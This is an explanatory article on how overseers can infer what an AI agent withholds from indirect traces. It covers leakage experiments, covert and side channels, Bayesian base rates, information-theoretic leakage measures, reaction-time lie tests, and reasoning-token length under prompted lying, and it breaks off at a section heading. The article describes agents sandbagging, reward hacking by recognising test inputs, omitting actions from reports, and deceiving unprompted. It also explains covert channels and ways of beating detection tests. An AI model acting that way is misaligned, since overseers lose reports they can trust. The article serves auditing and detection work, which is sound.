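# Inferring what an AI agent withholds from indirect behavioral traces

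## What an agent can withhold and what an overseer can still observe

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running other software, sending messages and reporting the result. It does not always report everything it knows or has done. A small body of research examines whether an overseer, the person, team or program responsible for checking the agent's conduct, can infer what was left out from the agent's other output. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case by giving eight commercial models a random number and instructing them to keep it private. The models never disclosed it in 160 direct requests. But when given harmless requests, typically for a list of numbers of the same length, most of the models gave answers that varied with the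 private number, often closely enough for a statistical model to reconstruct it. Answers to open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about it.

Someone who only read those answers would have found nothing wrong. Fairoze and colleagues point out that the usual privacy tests rely on a judge that looks for the secret verbatim, in paraphrase or by direct implication, and that such a judge would have passed these lists. The information was in which numbers appeared and which did not. That pattern is an example of a trace, which is any observable by-product of an agent's work other than its explicit statement on the matter in question.

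### What an agent may withhold

An agent withholds information when it does not report something it knows, can do or has done, although someone has asked or a report is due. This definition applies regardless of motive. An agent that keeps a customer's password private on instruction is properly withholding it. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its summary because the summary had to be short is also withholding information.

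The number in the opening case was a fact in the agent's context, which is the text a model has available while it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and stored memories. An agent that manages someone's affairs may need calendars, credentials, health records and financial data in its context, so it usually has something to protect. The model's knowledge and abilities are in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. No document lists everything a model can do, so developers find out by testing it. This makes sandbagging possible, where a model performs below its ability on a test while appearing to do its best.

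An agent may also withhold how it reached a result. For example, a programming agent asked to make a set of tests pass can write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, instead of writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. The agent may then present the result as an ordinary solution in its final report. An agent may also leave out an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message to another system.

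The value of inference depends on what the overseer can check directly. If an agent withholds a fact that is in its context, its operator can usually read the fact there, so inferring it is mainly useful to outsiders or to researchers who want a test with a known answer. Actions often leave entries in logs, if someone keeps the logs and the agent cannot alter them. A concealed ability leaves no such entry, so an overseer who suspects one has to look for evidence in the model's behavior or internals.

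What an overseer can observe also depends on how the agent withholds. If the agent refuses to answer, the overseer learns that there may be something to find and lacks only its content. An agent that feigns ignorance, by claiming not to know or by answering wrongly on purpose, also hides that there is anything to find, and its answers may look just like those of a model that really cannot do better. If the agent omits something from a report, every sentence in the report can still be true, so the overseer may have no false statement to examine.

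### Which traces exist and who can see them

An overseer with black-box access sees only a model's inputs, outputs and metadata, such as response times. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Fairoze and colleagues use "black-box" more strictly, to mean access to the generated text alone, without the probabilities the model assigned to each token. They treat their results as a lower bound on what someone with white-box access could extract.

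Language models read and write text in short units called tokens. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the tokens in that reasoning are called reasoning tokens. Developers often hide this reasoning from the user but still report the token count as metadata, commonly because they charge by the token. A user who cannot read the reasoning may therefore know exactly how long it was in tokens.

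Four parties can observe an agent, and each sees something different. The user sends the requests, a network operator carries the traffic, a cloud provider runs the machines, and the developer trains the model and often serves it. One company can fill several of these roles. The entries below describe the typical arrangement, but contracts or technical settings can change any of them.

| Trace | User | Network operator | Cloud provider | Developer |
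|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout of answers | Yes | Not through encryption | Not normally | Yes |
| Patterns across many answers | In the user's own requests | No | Not normally | Across users, if it keeps records |
| Response time | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from machine activity | Yes |
| Amount of reasoning | Often, as a token count | At most a hint from delays | At most a hint from machine activity | Yes, usually with the text |
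| Actions, such as file changes and program calls | On the user's own systems | Only connections to other machines | On the machines it runs | Those that pass through its software |
| Size and timing of network traffic | At the user's end | Yes | Yes | At its own servers |
| Use of processors, memory and electricity | No | No | Yes | On machines it controls |

An overseer can observe some of these traces without instruments. In an experiment from *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model was given the secret word "lighthouse" and told not to reveal it. It wrote a story about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to check a great lens above the Atlantic. The word was guessed in the first round.

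Other traces are informative only when measured. Encryption hides the text of a conversation from a network operator, but the sizes of the data packets and the gaps between them remain visible. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents a method that uses these two features to infer the topic of a user's prompt while the answer streams back. The hidden information belongs to the user, so the study is evidence about what packets reveal, not about concealment by an agent. The paper also lists earlier work that used the lengths of individual tokens, the total number of output tokens, shortcuts that speed up text generation, and memory shared by several users.

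### The confinement problem and covert channels

The idea that a program's side effects carry information is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. A service that does its job badly at least leaves incorrect output as evidence, but the customer will generally see no sign if it passes the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak data in this way.

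Lampson listed ways the service could leak data. It could write to a file in its owner's directory or send its owner a message. Less obviously, it could encode data in the amount charged on the bill, since the owner receives a copy. Lampson estimated that even a tightly restricted form of bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. The service could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, while another program running at the same time measures the machine's performance and decodes the message. This last method is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that a suitable code would get the message through as long as the effect on performance was not zero.

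Lampson called paths like the system load "covert channels", meaning "those not intended for information transfer at all". He classed the bill for using a program separately, as a legitimate channel with extra information encoded in it. Later usage is often looser. Here the term means a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to pass information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such path in a system of even moderate complexity. An agent may therefore have ways to pass information that nobody has listed, and its work may also produce traces that could help an overseer but that nobody has thought to read.

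Practitioners sometimes underestimated the noisy channels. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that timing channels in Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague, Bob Mullen, showed him two programs. A phrase typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later. The sender caused page faults, the short pauses while the system fetches a block of memory that a program needs, and the receiver measured how long they took.

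### Side channels: passwords, keys and power

Unlike the deliberate signal from Mullen's sender, a side channel is a trace that reveals information without anyone intending it to. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. If the stored password is ABCDE, the guess XBCDE fails after one comparison and the guess ABXDE after three. The error message is the same both times, but it takes slightly longer to appear for the second guess, so anyone who can time the responses precisely enough learns that this guess began correctly. The guesser can then work out the password one character at a time instead of having to guess it all at once.

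Tenex, a 1970s operating system, had a fault of this type, but it leaked information through memory access rather than timing. The password check moved on to a further block of memory only if the preceding characters were correct, and the system reported the attempt. Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, calculated that with 128 possible characters, this report let a guesser find a password of length $n$ in about $64n$ tries on average, compared with $128^n/2$ without it. For eight characters, that means 512 tries instead of about 36 quadrillion. The designers had added a three-second delay after each wrong password to stop rapid guessing, but over 512 tries this added up to less than half an hour.

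Cryptographic keys have a similar weakness. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, studied encryption methods that raise a message $y$ to a secret power $x$ and keep the remainder after division by a public number. A common procedure goes through the binary digits of $x$ in turn, squaring at every digit and multiplying again only where the digit is 1. The time each step takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. An observer who knows the messages and the total times can guess the next digit, calculate how long that step would have taken for each message, and subtract that time from the measured total.

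The total time is $T = e + \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} t_i$, where $t_i$ is the time spent on digit $i$ of $w$ and $e$ is measurement error and overhead. If the observer guesses the first $b$ digits correctly and subtracts their times, the remaining variance is $\mathrm{Var}(e) + (w-b)\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$, so each correct digit reduces it by $\mathrm{Var}(t)$. After a wrong digit, the observer subtracts times for steps the machine never performed, and the variance grows. The better guess is therefore the one that leaves the lower variance.

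On Kocher's test machine, a complete operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a millisecond. With 250 timings, subtracting the time for a correct step still left less scatter than subtracting the time for an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. Kocher treated the task as signal detection, where the signal is the variation due to the digit in question and the noise comes from measurement error and the digits still unknown. Together, signal and noise determine how many measurements the observer needs.

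A chip's power use can reveal its secret key, as its timing can. In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) measured the power that chips drew during encryption. They called each set of measurements a trace, a narrower use of the word than the one here. One plot from a smart card clearly showed the 16 rounds of a standard cipher. To detect fainter effects, they guessed part of the key, used the guess to predict one bit inside the calculation, and sorted the traces into two groups according to that prediction. Then they subtracted one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate, while a right guess leaves spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 products with power analysis. In an interview with the trade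 publication GCN (2008), Kocher compared the technique to listening to the clicks of a safe. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000), which built on the timing work, introduced the term "side-channel cryptanalysis" for codebreaking that uses data from a cipher's implementation.

### From attacker to auditor

The same physical effect can be either type of channel, depending on whether someone is using it to send information. Memory delays were a covert channel in Mullen's demonstration, but they are a side channel when a password check happens to cause them. A covert channel has an intended receiver who knows the code, and the overseer is normally not that receiver. With a side channel, nobody has agreed on a code, so the observer has to learn from examples how the trace depends on the hidden fact.

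In security research, the observer is an attacker. Fairoze and colleagues apply that framing to language models. Their observer is an adversary seeking a user's private data, and they regard the leak as a danger. An overseer who applies the same method to an agent is an auditor with a legitimate interest in the answer, but the statistics are the same. Fairoze and colleagues wrote their own confidential instructions, inserted numbers they chose, and trained a decoder, a statistical model that guesses the withheld information from traces, on the resulting answers. An auditor can do the same with a model that has been given a known secret.

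Auditing an agent differs from attacking a cryptographic key, and some of the differences make the auditor's job harder. A key stays the same over thousands of operations, and Kocher notes that the timing attack fails if the machine picks a new secret exponent each time. An agent that leaves one action out of one report may supply only a single set of traces. An attacker can also check a recovered key immediately by trying it, whereas an auditor who suspects a concealed shortcut may have no such quick test, and a false accusation does harm. But the auditor often controls the agent, and can then run it again on similar tasks to collect a baseline, meaning measurements of the same kind from work in which the agent withholds nothing. An eavesdropper on a network can rarely do this.

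## Stating the question and measuring how much a trace reveals

An overseer has to list the possible answers before treating a slow response as evidence of anything. For example, the delay might be more probable if the agent deleted a file than if it didn't, but no more probable if it copied one than if it didn't. The length of the list largely determines how hard the question is.

An overseer can ask three questions about what an agent is hiding, and answering each takes more information from the trace than answering the one before. The first is whether the agent is hiding anything, which has two possible answers. The second is which of several candidates it is hiding. If the overseer suspects that the agent deleted one of five files or none, this question has six possible answers. The third is what the agent is hiding when the overseer has no list of candidates. Anyone who can name the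 deleted file also knows that the agent deleted one, but knowing that a file was deleted isn't enough to name it.

Fairoze and colleagues describe how to break a question with many possible answers into yes/no questions. Singling out one of $m$ candidates takes at most $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ yes/no questions, so a two-digit number needs 7 and a four-digit number needs 14. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, all 7 are right 48% of the time and all 14 are right 23% of the time. The method fails for a secret in ordinary language, which has no finite list of candidates to divide, and Fairoze and colleagues did not attempt that case.

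The list also limits what an observer can find. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder for numbers always returns a fixed number of digits, so the observer has to know the length of the secret beforehand. Asking "Is anything hidden?" may not avoid this problem, because a deleted file, a concealed ability and a private number may leave quite different traces. An overseer who looks for signs of deleted files and finds none has learned little about concealed abilities or private numbers.

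### The predicate inference game

Fairoze and colleagues frame the yes/no question as a game about a predicate, which is a property that a context either has or lacks, such as mentioning a pregnancy. A challenger draws a context at random from a distribution the observer knows and gives it to the model. The observer sends the model $k$ prompts from an allowed set, sees the response to each, and guesses whether the context has the property. The observer wins if the guess is right. The allowed set can be as narrow as a single harmless request, in which case the game measures what ordinary output reveals.

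The observer prepares before the game starts. This means writing many practice contexts, some with the property and some without, and recording how the model responds to the allowed prompts in each. From these records the observer estimates $P(r \mid p, b)$, the probability of response $r$ to prompt $p$ when the true answer is $b$ (1 for yes, 0 for no). During the game, the observer collects the real responses and calculates how probable they would be under each answer:

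$$L_b = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$$

The observer guesses the answer with the higher $L_b$. If the responses are three times as probable when the context mentions a pregnancy as when it doesn't, the observer guesses that it mentions one.

Nobody can tabulate the probabilities of every email a model might write, so Fairoze and colleagues approximated them by training smaller language models on the practice responses. For two-digit numbers, a full set of 10,000 practice queries cost about $3 to $523, depending on the model studied.

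Choosing the answer with the higher $L_b$ gives the fewest errors only if both answers were equally probable at the start. They are not equally probable for an overseer who checks thousands of reports, most of which are complete.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule combines the evidence from a trace $t$ with what the observer believed before seeing it. In odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid t)}{P(\text{no} \mid t)} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \times \frac{P(t \mid \text{yes})}{P(t \mid \text{no})}$$

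The odds before seeing the trace usually come from the base rate, the share of all cases in which the answer is yes. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the trace does not change the odds, however strange it looks.

Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to judge, from routine text by Claude Opus 4.6, whether a particular memory about the user had been in the model's context. At the default setting, it flagged 63.8% of the cases where the memory was present (the true-positive rate). They also report an "advantage", the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, of 0.319, so the classifier also flagged 31.9% of the cases where the memory was absent. A flag is twice as probable when the memory is present, so it doubles the odds that the memory was there, and the resulting probability still depends strongly on the base rate.

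If half of all contexts contain the memory, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and is right 67% of the time. If one in ten contains it, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and is right 18% of the time. If one in a hundred contains it, a flag is right 2% of the time.

An observer can also make the classifier stricter, so that it flags only the cases it scores highest. Fairoze and colleagues did this to compare the classifier with a language model that checked the same text for explicit mentions of the memory and had a false-positive rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the classifier caught 14.0% of the cases that contained the memory, and the language model caught 8.2%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain the memory.

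| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, default setting | 64 | 287 | 36 | 18% |
| Classifier, strict setting | 14 | 22 | 86 | 39% |
| Language model looking for explicit mentions | 8 | 22 | 92 | 28% |

If every flag led to an accusation, most accusations would be false at either setting of the classifier. The default setting could still help an overseer decide where to look more closely, since it flags only 351 of the 1,000 cases and catches 64 of the 100 positives. The strict setting flags far fewer cases but misses most of the positives. The base rate of one in ten is an assumption, and overseers of real agents will seldom have a measured rate to use instead. The experiment also covered only one user's profile.

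### Leakage in bits

A likelihood ratio describes one observation. To describe a trace as a whole, researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. They commonly express the uncertainty about a secret $S$ as its Shannon entropy, in bits:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s) \log_2 P(s)$$

Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, interpret this as a lower bound on the average number of yes/no questions that an observer must ask to determine the secret. A random two-digit number has $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64 bits. The mutual information between the secret and a trace $T$ is

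$$I(S;T) = H(S) - H(S \mid T)$$

where $H(S \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the trace. It is zero if the trace does not depend on the secret. In an example from Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a program copies the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number to its output. It leaks 5 bits and leaves 27.

By this measure, the memory classifier's flags reveal very little. With one positive case in ten, an observer starts with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each case. Knowing whether the classifier flagged the case removes 0.027 bits at the default setting and 0.016 bits at the strict setting. A strict flag is better evidence, but it occurs so rarely that the observer learns less on average.

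More sophisticated analysis of the same trace cannot get around this limit. Suppose an observer calculates some result $A$ from the trace alone, such as a score or a decoder's guess. The data-processing inequality states that $I(S;A) \le I(S;T)$. The proof splits the information in the trace and the result together in two ways:

$$I(S;T) + I(S;A \mid T) = I(S;A) + I(S;T \mid A)$$

Because the observer calculated $A$ from $T$, $A$ adds no information once $T$ is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. A better decoder can recover more of what a trace contains, but the overseer needs further readings or a different trace to learn more than that.

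Fairoze and colleagues' results are consistent with such a ceiling. In their tests with two-digit numbers, decoders for the leakier models stopped improving after training on about 200 to 400 randomly drawn secrets, some of them repeats. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, more training data never raised the decoder's accuracy above chance. However, the inequality works in only one direction. A decoder's failure does not prove that the trace contains no information about the secret, because another decoder might succeed.

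Their estimates of remaining uncertainty depend on the decoder in the same way. For GPT-5.4 nano, one decoder's estimates ranged from 10.65 to 11.52 bits across five wordings of the confidentiality instruction, although a two-digit number has only 6.64 bits of uncertainty to begin with. The decoder assigned high probability to wrong answers, so an observer would have done better to treat all numbers as equally likely.

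### Observers who choose their queries

A measure of how much a single run reveals can understate what an observer may learn. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, points out that an attacker can run a program many times and may control part of its input. An overseer who can rerun an agent has the same advantage.

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) analyzes an observer who chooses each query based on earlier results. Each query sorts the possible keys into groups that would produce the same reading. From the reading, the observer learns which group contains the real key, and the next query divides that group further.

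They illustrate this with four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three available queries. Query X separates key 1 from the rest, query Y separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and query Z separates key 4 from the rest. An observer who starts with Y can then identify the key by using X if it is 1 or 2, or Z if it is 3 or 4. The uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0. An observer who has to pick two queries in advance cannot guarantee identifying the key, because X and Y together leave keys 3 and 4 indistinguishable, X and Z leave 2 and 3, and Y and Z leave 1 and 2.

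Checking every possible plan to find the best one quickly becomes infeasible as the number of steps grows. Köpf and Basin therefore approximate the best plan by choosing, at each step, the query that leaves the least expected uncertainty. They applied this method to simulated circuits with keys of 2 to 8 bits. For a circuit that performs exponentiation, one timing measurement did not determine the key, but a second could reveal the rest of it.

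Backes and Köpf extended the comparison to observers who see the inputs but cannot choose them, and to observers who cannot see them. They proved that for any number of readings, an observer who chooses the inputs learns at least as much as one who only sees them, who in turn learns at least as much as one who cannot see them. On the same exponentiation circuit, an observer who could not see the inputs got almost half of the information about the key from the first reading. Later readings added much less, though enough of them would still have revealed the whole key.

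Even unlimited readings may not reveal the whole secret. Backes and Köpf proved that an observer who cannot see the inputs eventually learns how often each reading occurs, and nothing more. If two secrets produce the same readings equally often, the observer can never tell them apart. Suppose each reading reveals one digit of a four-digit binary key, from a random position that the observer does not learn. The observer can eventually work out how many digits are 1, but not their order. On average, about 2 of the key's 4 bits remain unknown.

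These models assume noiseless readings and exact knowledge of how the system responds to each key. An overseer of a language model has neither, and a mistake in an early step can misdirect the later ones. When Fairoze and colleagues chose each prompt based on the digits already recovered, their success rate on four-digit numbers rose from 44% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 but fell from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

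### Average uncertainty and the chance of a correct guess

Smith argued in 2009 that mutual information can be a poor guide to how easily an observer could guess a secret, because it is an average. The argument, reproduced in slides from Aarhus University, compares two programs that handle a random secret of $8k$ bits. With $k = 8$, the secret has 64 bits. Program A outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs the number 1. Program B always outputs the last 9 bits of the secret.

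For $k = 8$, program A leaks about 8.2 bits ($k + 0.169$) and program B leaks 9 ($k + 1$), so by this measure B is slightly worse for the owner of the secret. But A reveals the whole secret one time in eight, whereas someone who sees B's output has only a 1 in $2^{55}$ chance ($1/2^{7k-1}$) of guessing the rest.

Smith proposed starting instead from what he called vulnerability, the probability that the observer's best single guess is right. Before the observer sees a trace, this is $V(S) = \max_s P(s)$. Afterwards, it is

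$$V(S \mid T) = \sum_t P(t) \max_s P(s \mid t)$$

and the leakage in bits is $\log_2 \left( V(S \mid T) / V(S) \right)$. The order of the steps matters here. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique warn that taking the logarithm for each trace first and averaging afterwards could produce negative leakage. On Smith's measure, program B still leaks 9 bits, but program A leaks about 61.

This measure has a limitation too, because it can give the same score to programs that are useful in different ways. A third program, which outputs everything except the last 3 bits, also scores 61. It always narrows the secret down to eight possibilities but never reveals all of it. An observer who can check eight candidates would prefer this program to A, because checking them all always finds the secret. An observer who gets only one guess has the same chance with either program, but with A can tell when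 the guess is certain to be right. An overseer therefore has to decide what the inference is for before choosing a measure. A trace that is usually useless but occasionally conclusive scores badly on average, yet it can be valuable to someone who acts only on the conclusive cases.

In measurements of language models, a decoder can also be accurate without being certain. Fairoze and colleagues identified every two-digit number in their test set for Claude Opus 4.6, but they estimated that at least 2.06 of the 6.64 bits of uncertainty remained. Their decoder ranked the right number first but still gave substantial probability to others.

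### Adding up weak readings

One weak reading is rarely enough to determine the true answer, but several together may be. An observer can multiply the readings' likelihood ratios if the readings are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one reading doesn't help predict another. Backes and Köpf could assume independence for their circuit because each run used a freshly drawn input.

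Suppose an overseer has ten independent tests, each of which flags two-thirds of the cases in which an agent withheld something and one-third of the cases in which it did not. A flag doubles the odds of withholding, and no flag halves them. If one case in ten involves withholding, a single flag raises the probability to 18%, the same as for the memory classifier at its default setting. Seven flags out of ten multiply the odds by $2^7/2^3 = 16$, from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%. Ten flags multiply them by 1,024, which gives 99%.

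If the overseer acts only on cases with seven or more flags, the overseer catches 56% of the cases in which the agent withheld something and wrongly selects 2% of the others. The agent withheld something in about three-quarters of the selected cases.

All this fails if the readings share a cause. Suppose the ten tests all use response times from the same afternoon, and on 5% of afternoons the server is so busy that every test produces a flag, whatever the agent did. Ten flags now occur in about 5.0% of the cases with nothing withheld and 6.6% of the cases with something withheld. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.3 instead of 1,024, and the probability that the agent withheld something is 13% instead of 99%. Seven flags still give a probability of 64%, because a busy server always produces ten. An overseer who multiplied the ratios anyway would be most confident after ten flags, when the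 server is probably to blame.

Baseline runs, in which the agent is withholding nothing, can expose the problem before it does harm. If the readings rise and fall together in those runs, the overseer should not count them as separate evidence.

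## Comparing response times and amounts of reasoning

The best-studied method for inferring concealed knowledge from response times comes from psychology and relies on a baseline that the tester collects from the same person in the same session. In the reaction-time concealed information test, a suspect sees words on a screen, one at a time, and presses a key to indicate whether each is familiar. *Dispersion matters* (Lukács and Specker, 2020) gives the example of a murder in which only the investigators and the killer know that the weapon was a rifle. The word "rifle" is the probe, and other weapons, such as "knife" and "rope", are the irrelevant items. The suspect denies recognizing any of them. The killer usually takes slightly longer to deny recognizing "rifle", because to an innocent suspect it is just another weapon but the killer knows it was used. The tester subtracts the average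 response time for the irrelevant items from the average for the probe.

A suspect who pressed "unfamiliar" every time without reading the words would show no difference. Testers therefore add a third type of word, called a target, which the suspect learns just before the test and must acknowledge. They also repeat each word many times, because the delay is only a few hundredths of a second. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of the test given to 292 people. Each person responded 288 times, including 48 times to a probe and 192 times to an irrelevant item, and saw a warning if a response took longer than 800 milliseconds.

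### How well the test works on people

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues) pooled 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, of the concealed information test and three other computerized lie tests. On average, people took 115 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth. In the concealed information test, the gap was 49 milliseconds. The standardized effect, which is the average gap divided by its standard deviation across people, was 1.26 across all four tests. It fell to 1.05 after a correction for small or null results that probably went unpublished. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large.

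Two earlier reviews of interview studies found that lying had almost no effect on response times (0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues attributed this to how the studies measured time. Researchers often used stopwatches, took few measurements, and did not press people to answer quickly. A pause in an ordinary conversation is therefore much weaker evidence of lying than the laboratory results might suggest.

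The usual explanation for the delay is that people must suppress the truthful response before giving the false one. To test this, klein Selle and colleagues had one group deny that the probes were familiar, while another group sorted the same words into cities and names, which required no denial. The delay was 36 milliseconds in the first group and 23 in the second. By that comparison, denial accounted for only about a third of the delay, and recognizing the word was enough to produce the rest. Lukács and Ansorge (2019) found in *Information leakage in the Response Time‐Based Concealed Information Test* that innocent people also slowed down if someone had told them the relevant details beforehand. The test therefore detects recognition, which may have an innocent explanation.

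The effect does not appear in every task either. *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* reports no effect in 8 of 16 comparisons in which cooperative witnesses responded to faces from an incident they had seen. *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* reports that crime-related cues made no reliable difference to how quickly people found items in a visual search.

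Even where the average effect is large, the test misclassifies many individuals. Lukács and Specker gathered data from 12 versions of the test that included people with nothing to conceal. The average gap between probe and irrelevant items was 36.8 milliseconds for people concealing something and 1.9 milliseconds for the others. But the gap varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 34 and 24 milliseconds. If both groups follow a normal curve, about 86% of the concealers are slower on the probe, but so are 53% of the others.

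A tester can require a larger gap before flagging anyone. When Lukács and Specker set the threshold for each version using data from the other 11, the test flagged 63% of the concealers on average and had a false-positive rate of 20%. If one suspect in ten is concealing something, about 26% of the suspects flagged at those rates would be concealers.

People who understand the test can sometimes defeat it. Suchotzki and colleagues separately pooled 17 studies that told participants how a test worked or how to beat it, and the standardized effect fell to 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A deadline for each response may prevent this. *How Vulnerable is the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test to Faking?* (2021) found in three experiments that participants given faking instructions could pass as innocent without a deadline, but not with one.

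### Does lying make a model reason for longer?

A language model's response time arises differently from a person's. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), the model first processes the prompt and then generates its output one token at a time. *Whisper Leak* notes that generation time is roughly proportional to the number of output tokens. A slow answer is therefore usually a long one, counting any hidden reasoning. If lying takes a model more effort, that effort should appear mainly as additional reasoning tokens.

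*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a stated rule to a case, some asked for facts, such as how most people define fraud, and some asked what a person ought to do. Three models answered every question in three roles: a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, and a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for whether something is true.

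Google's Gemma-4-e4b and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b ran locally, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ran on a commercial service. Morales and colleagues put the full set of questions to each model repeatedly and analyzed 20 rounds for Gemma, 19 for GPT-OSS and 11 for Qwen. The models chose the correct option at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, and an incorrect one 96% to 98% of the time when told to lie. Morales and colleagues excluded the few answers that did not fit the assigned role.

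A few very long stretches of reasoning would have dominated ordinary averages, so Morales and colleagues compared the logarithms of the token counts. The percentages in the table are therefore differences between geometric means.

| Model | Truth compared with lies | Truth compared with indifference | Indifference compared with lies | Correct answers in the indifferent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
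| Gemma | 10.3% fewer tokens | 9.4% fewer | No clear difference | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer tokens | 51.8% fewer | No clear difference | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer tokens | 75.3% fewer | 29.4% more | 41.2% |

Gemma used about 1.1 times as many reasoning tokens for a lie as for a truthful answer, GPT-OSS twice as many and Qwen three times as many. The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it covers only answers that came with some reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning for 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller, but for only 5.8% as a liar.

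The type of question mattered for Gemma too. Its lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truthful answers when it had to apply a rule, but the two did not clearly differ on questions of fact. Morales and colleagues suggest that the factual questions needed too few reasoning steps for a gap to appear. GPT-OSS used about half as many tokens for truthful answers as for lies on all three types of question.

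### Why the indifferent role matters

Morales and colleagues included the indifferent role as a control. They reasoned that a liar has to work out the truth, hold it back and find something else to say, while someone who does not care about the truth can skip all of this. They therefore expected the indifferent role to use the fewest tokens of the three. But it used more than the truth-teller role in every model, and more than the liar role in Qwen.

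The GPT-OSS result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that extra reasoning goes into producing false answers. In the indifferent role, the model chose the correct option about three-quarters of the time, yet it used roughly twice as many reasoning tokens as in the truth-teller role, so much of the additional reasoning must have ended in a correct answer.

A simpler explanation is that the liar and indifferent roles are harder to follow. In excerpts that Morales and colleagues quote, Qwen repeatedly reconsiders whether a liar has to pick a false option and whether an indifferent speaker may answer correctly, which it doesn't have to decide as a truth-teller. The liar also had three acceptable options where the truth-teller had one, and the models sometimes used tokens to choose among them or look for the most convincing. Training may also contribute, since developers train these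 models to be honest and Qwen sometimes considered in its reasoning whether the role was a safety test.

Morales and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of reasoning occurred, so their data cannot show how much each one added. The control was also flawed because every question included an instruction to think carefully, step by step, which contradicts an instruction not to care about the truth. GPT-OSS sometimes commented on this conflict in its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether lying itself takes a model extra effort, but it does show that an unusual instruction can lengthen reasoning about as much as an instruction to lie.

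### Long reasoning without instructions to lie

Other experiments give an overseer further reason not to treat long reasoning as a sign of dishonesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. For example, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The models had to choose an option either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64. They favored the honest option about 80% of the time when they chose immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally made them more honest.

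This does not contradict Morales and colleagues, who set the honesty and measured the reasoning, whereas Yuan and colleagues set the amount of reasoning and measured honesty. Morales and colleagues suggest that honesty may be a default for these models, so that acting against it takes extra reasoning. But in the dilemmas, longer reasoning went with more honest choices, so an overseer who took length as a warning would have been more suspicious of the answers that tended to be honest. Length is also a poor sign that a model has taken a concealed shortcut.

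Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict another model's choice from its reasoning, after removing any statement of the decision. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. This is one reason to look for signs of deception that do not depend on what the reasoning says.

There is less evidence about deception that nobody requested. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games in which they could message the other player. All 18 misrepresented their own actions in at least some conditions, without being told to. According to Morales and colleagues, a later version of this work examined the reasoning of four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and found that it was longer in rounds where they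 misrepresented their actions. This supports the link between deception and longer reasoning, but Taylor and Bergen had not planned the analysis in advance, and a model might also reason for longer because a round presents a harder choice.

The direction of the effect may also depend on what the observer counts. Morales and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon report by Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy, who found that GPT-3.5-turbo produced fewer tokens when it was deceptive. That model does not reason before it answers, so they counted the tokens in the answer.

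### Why a difference between groups is not a detector

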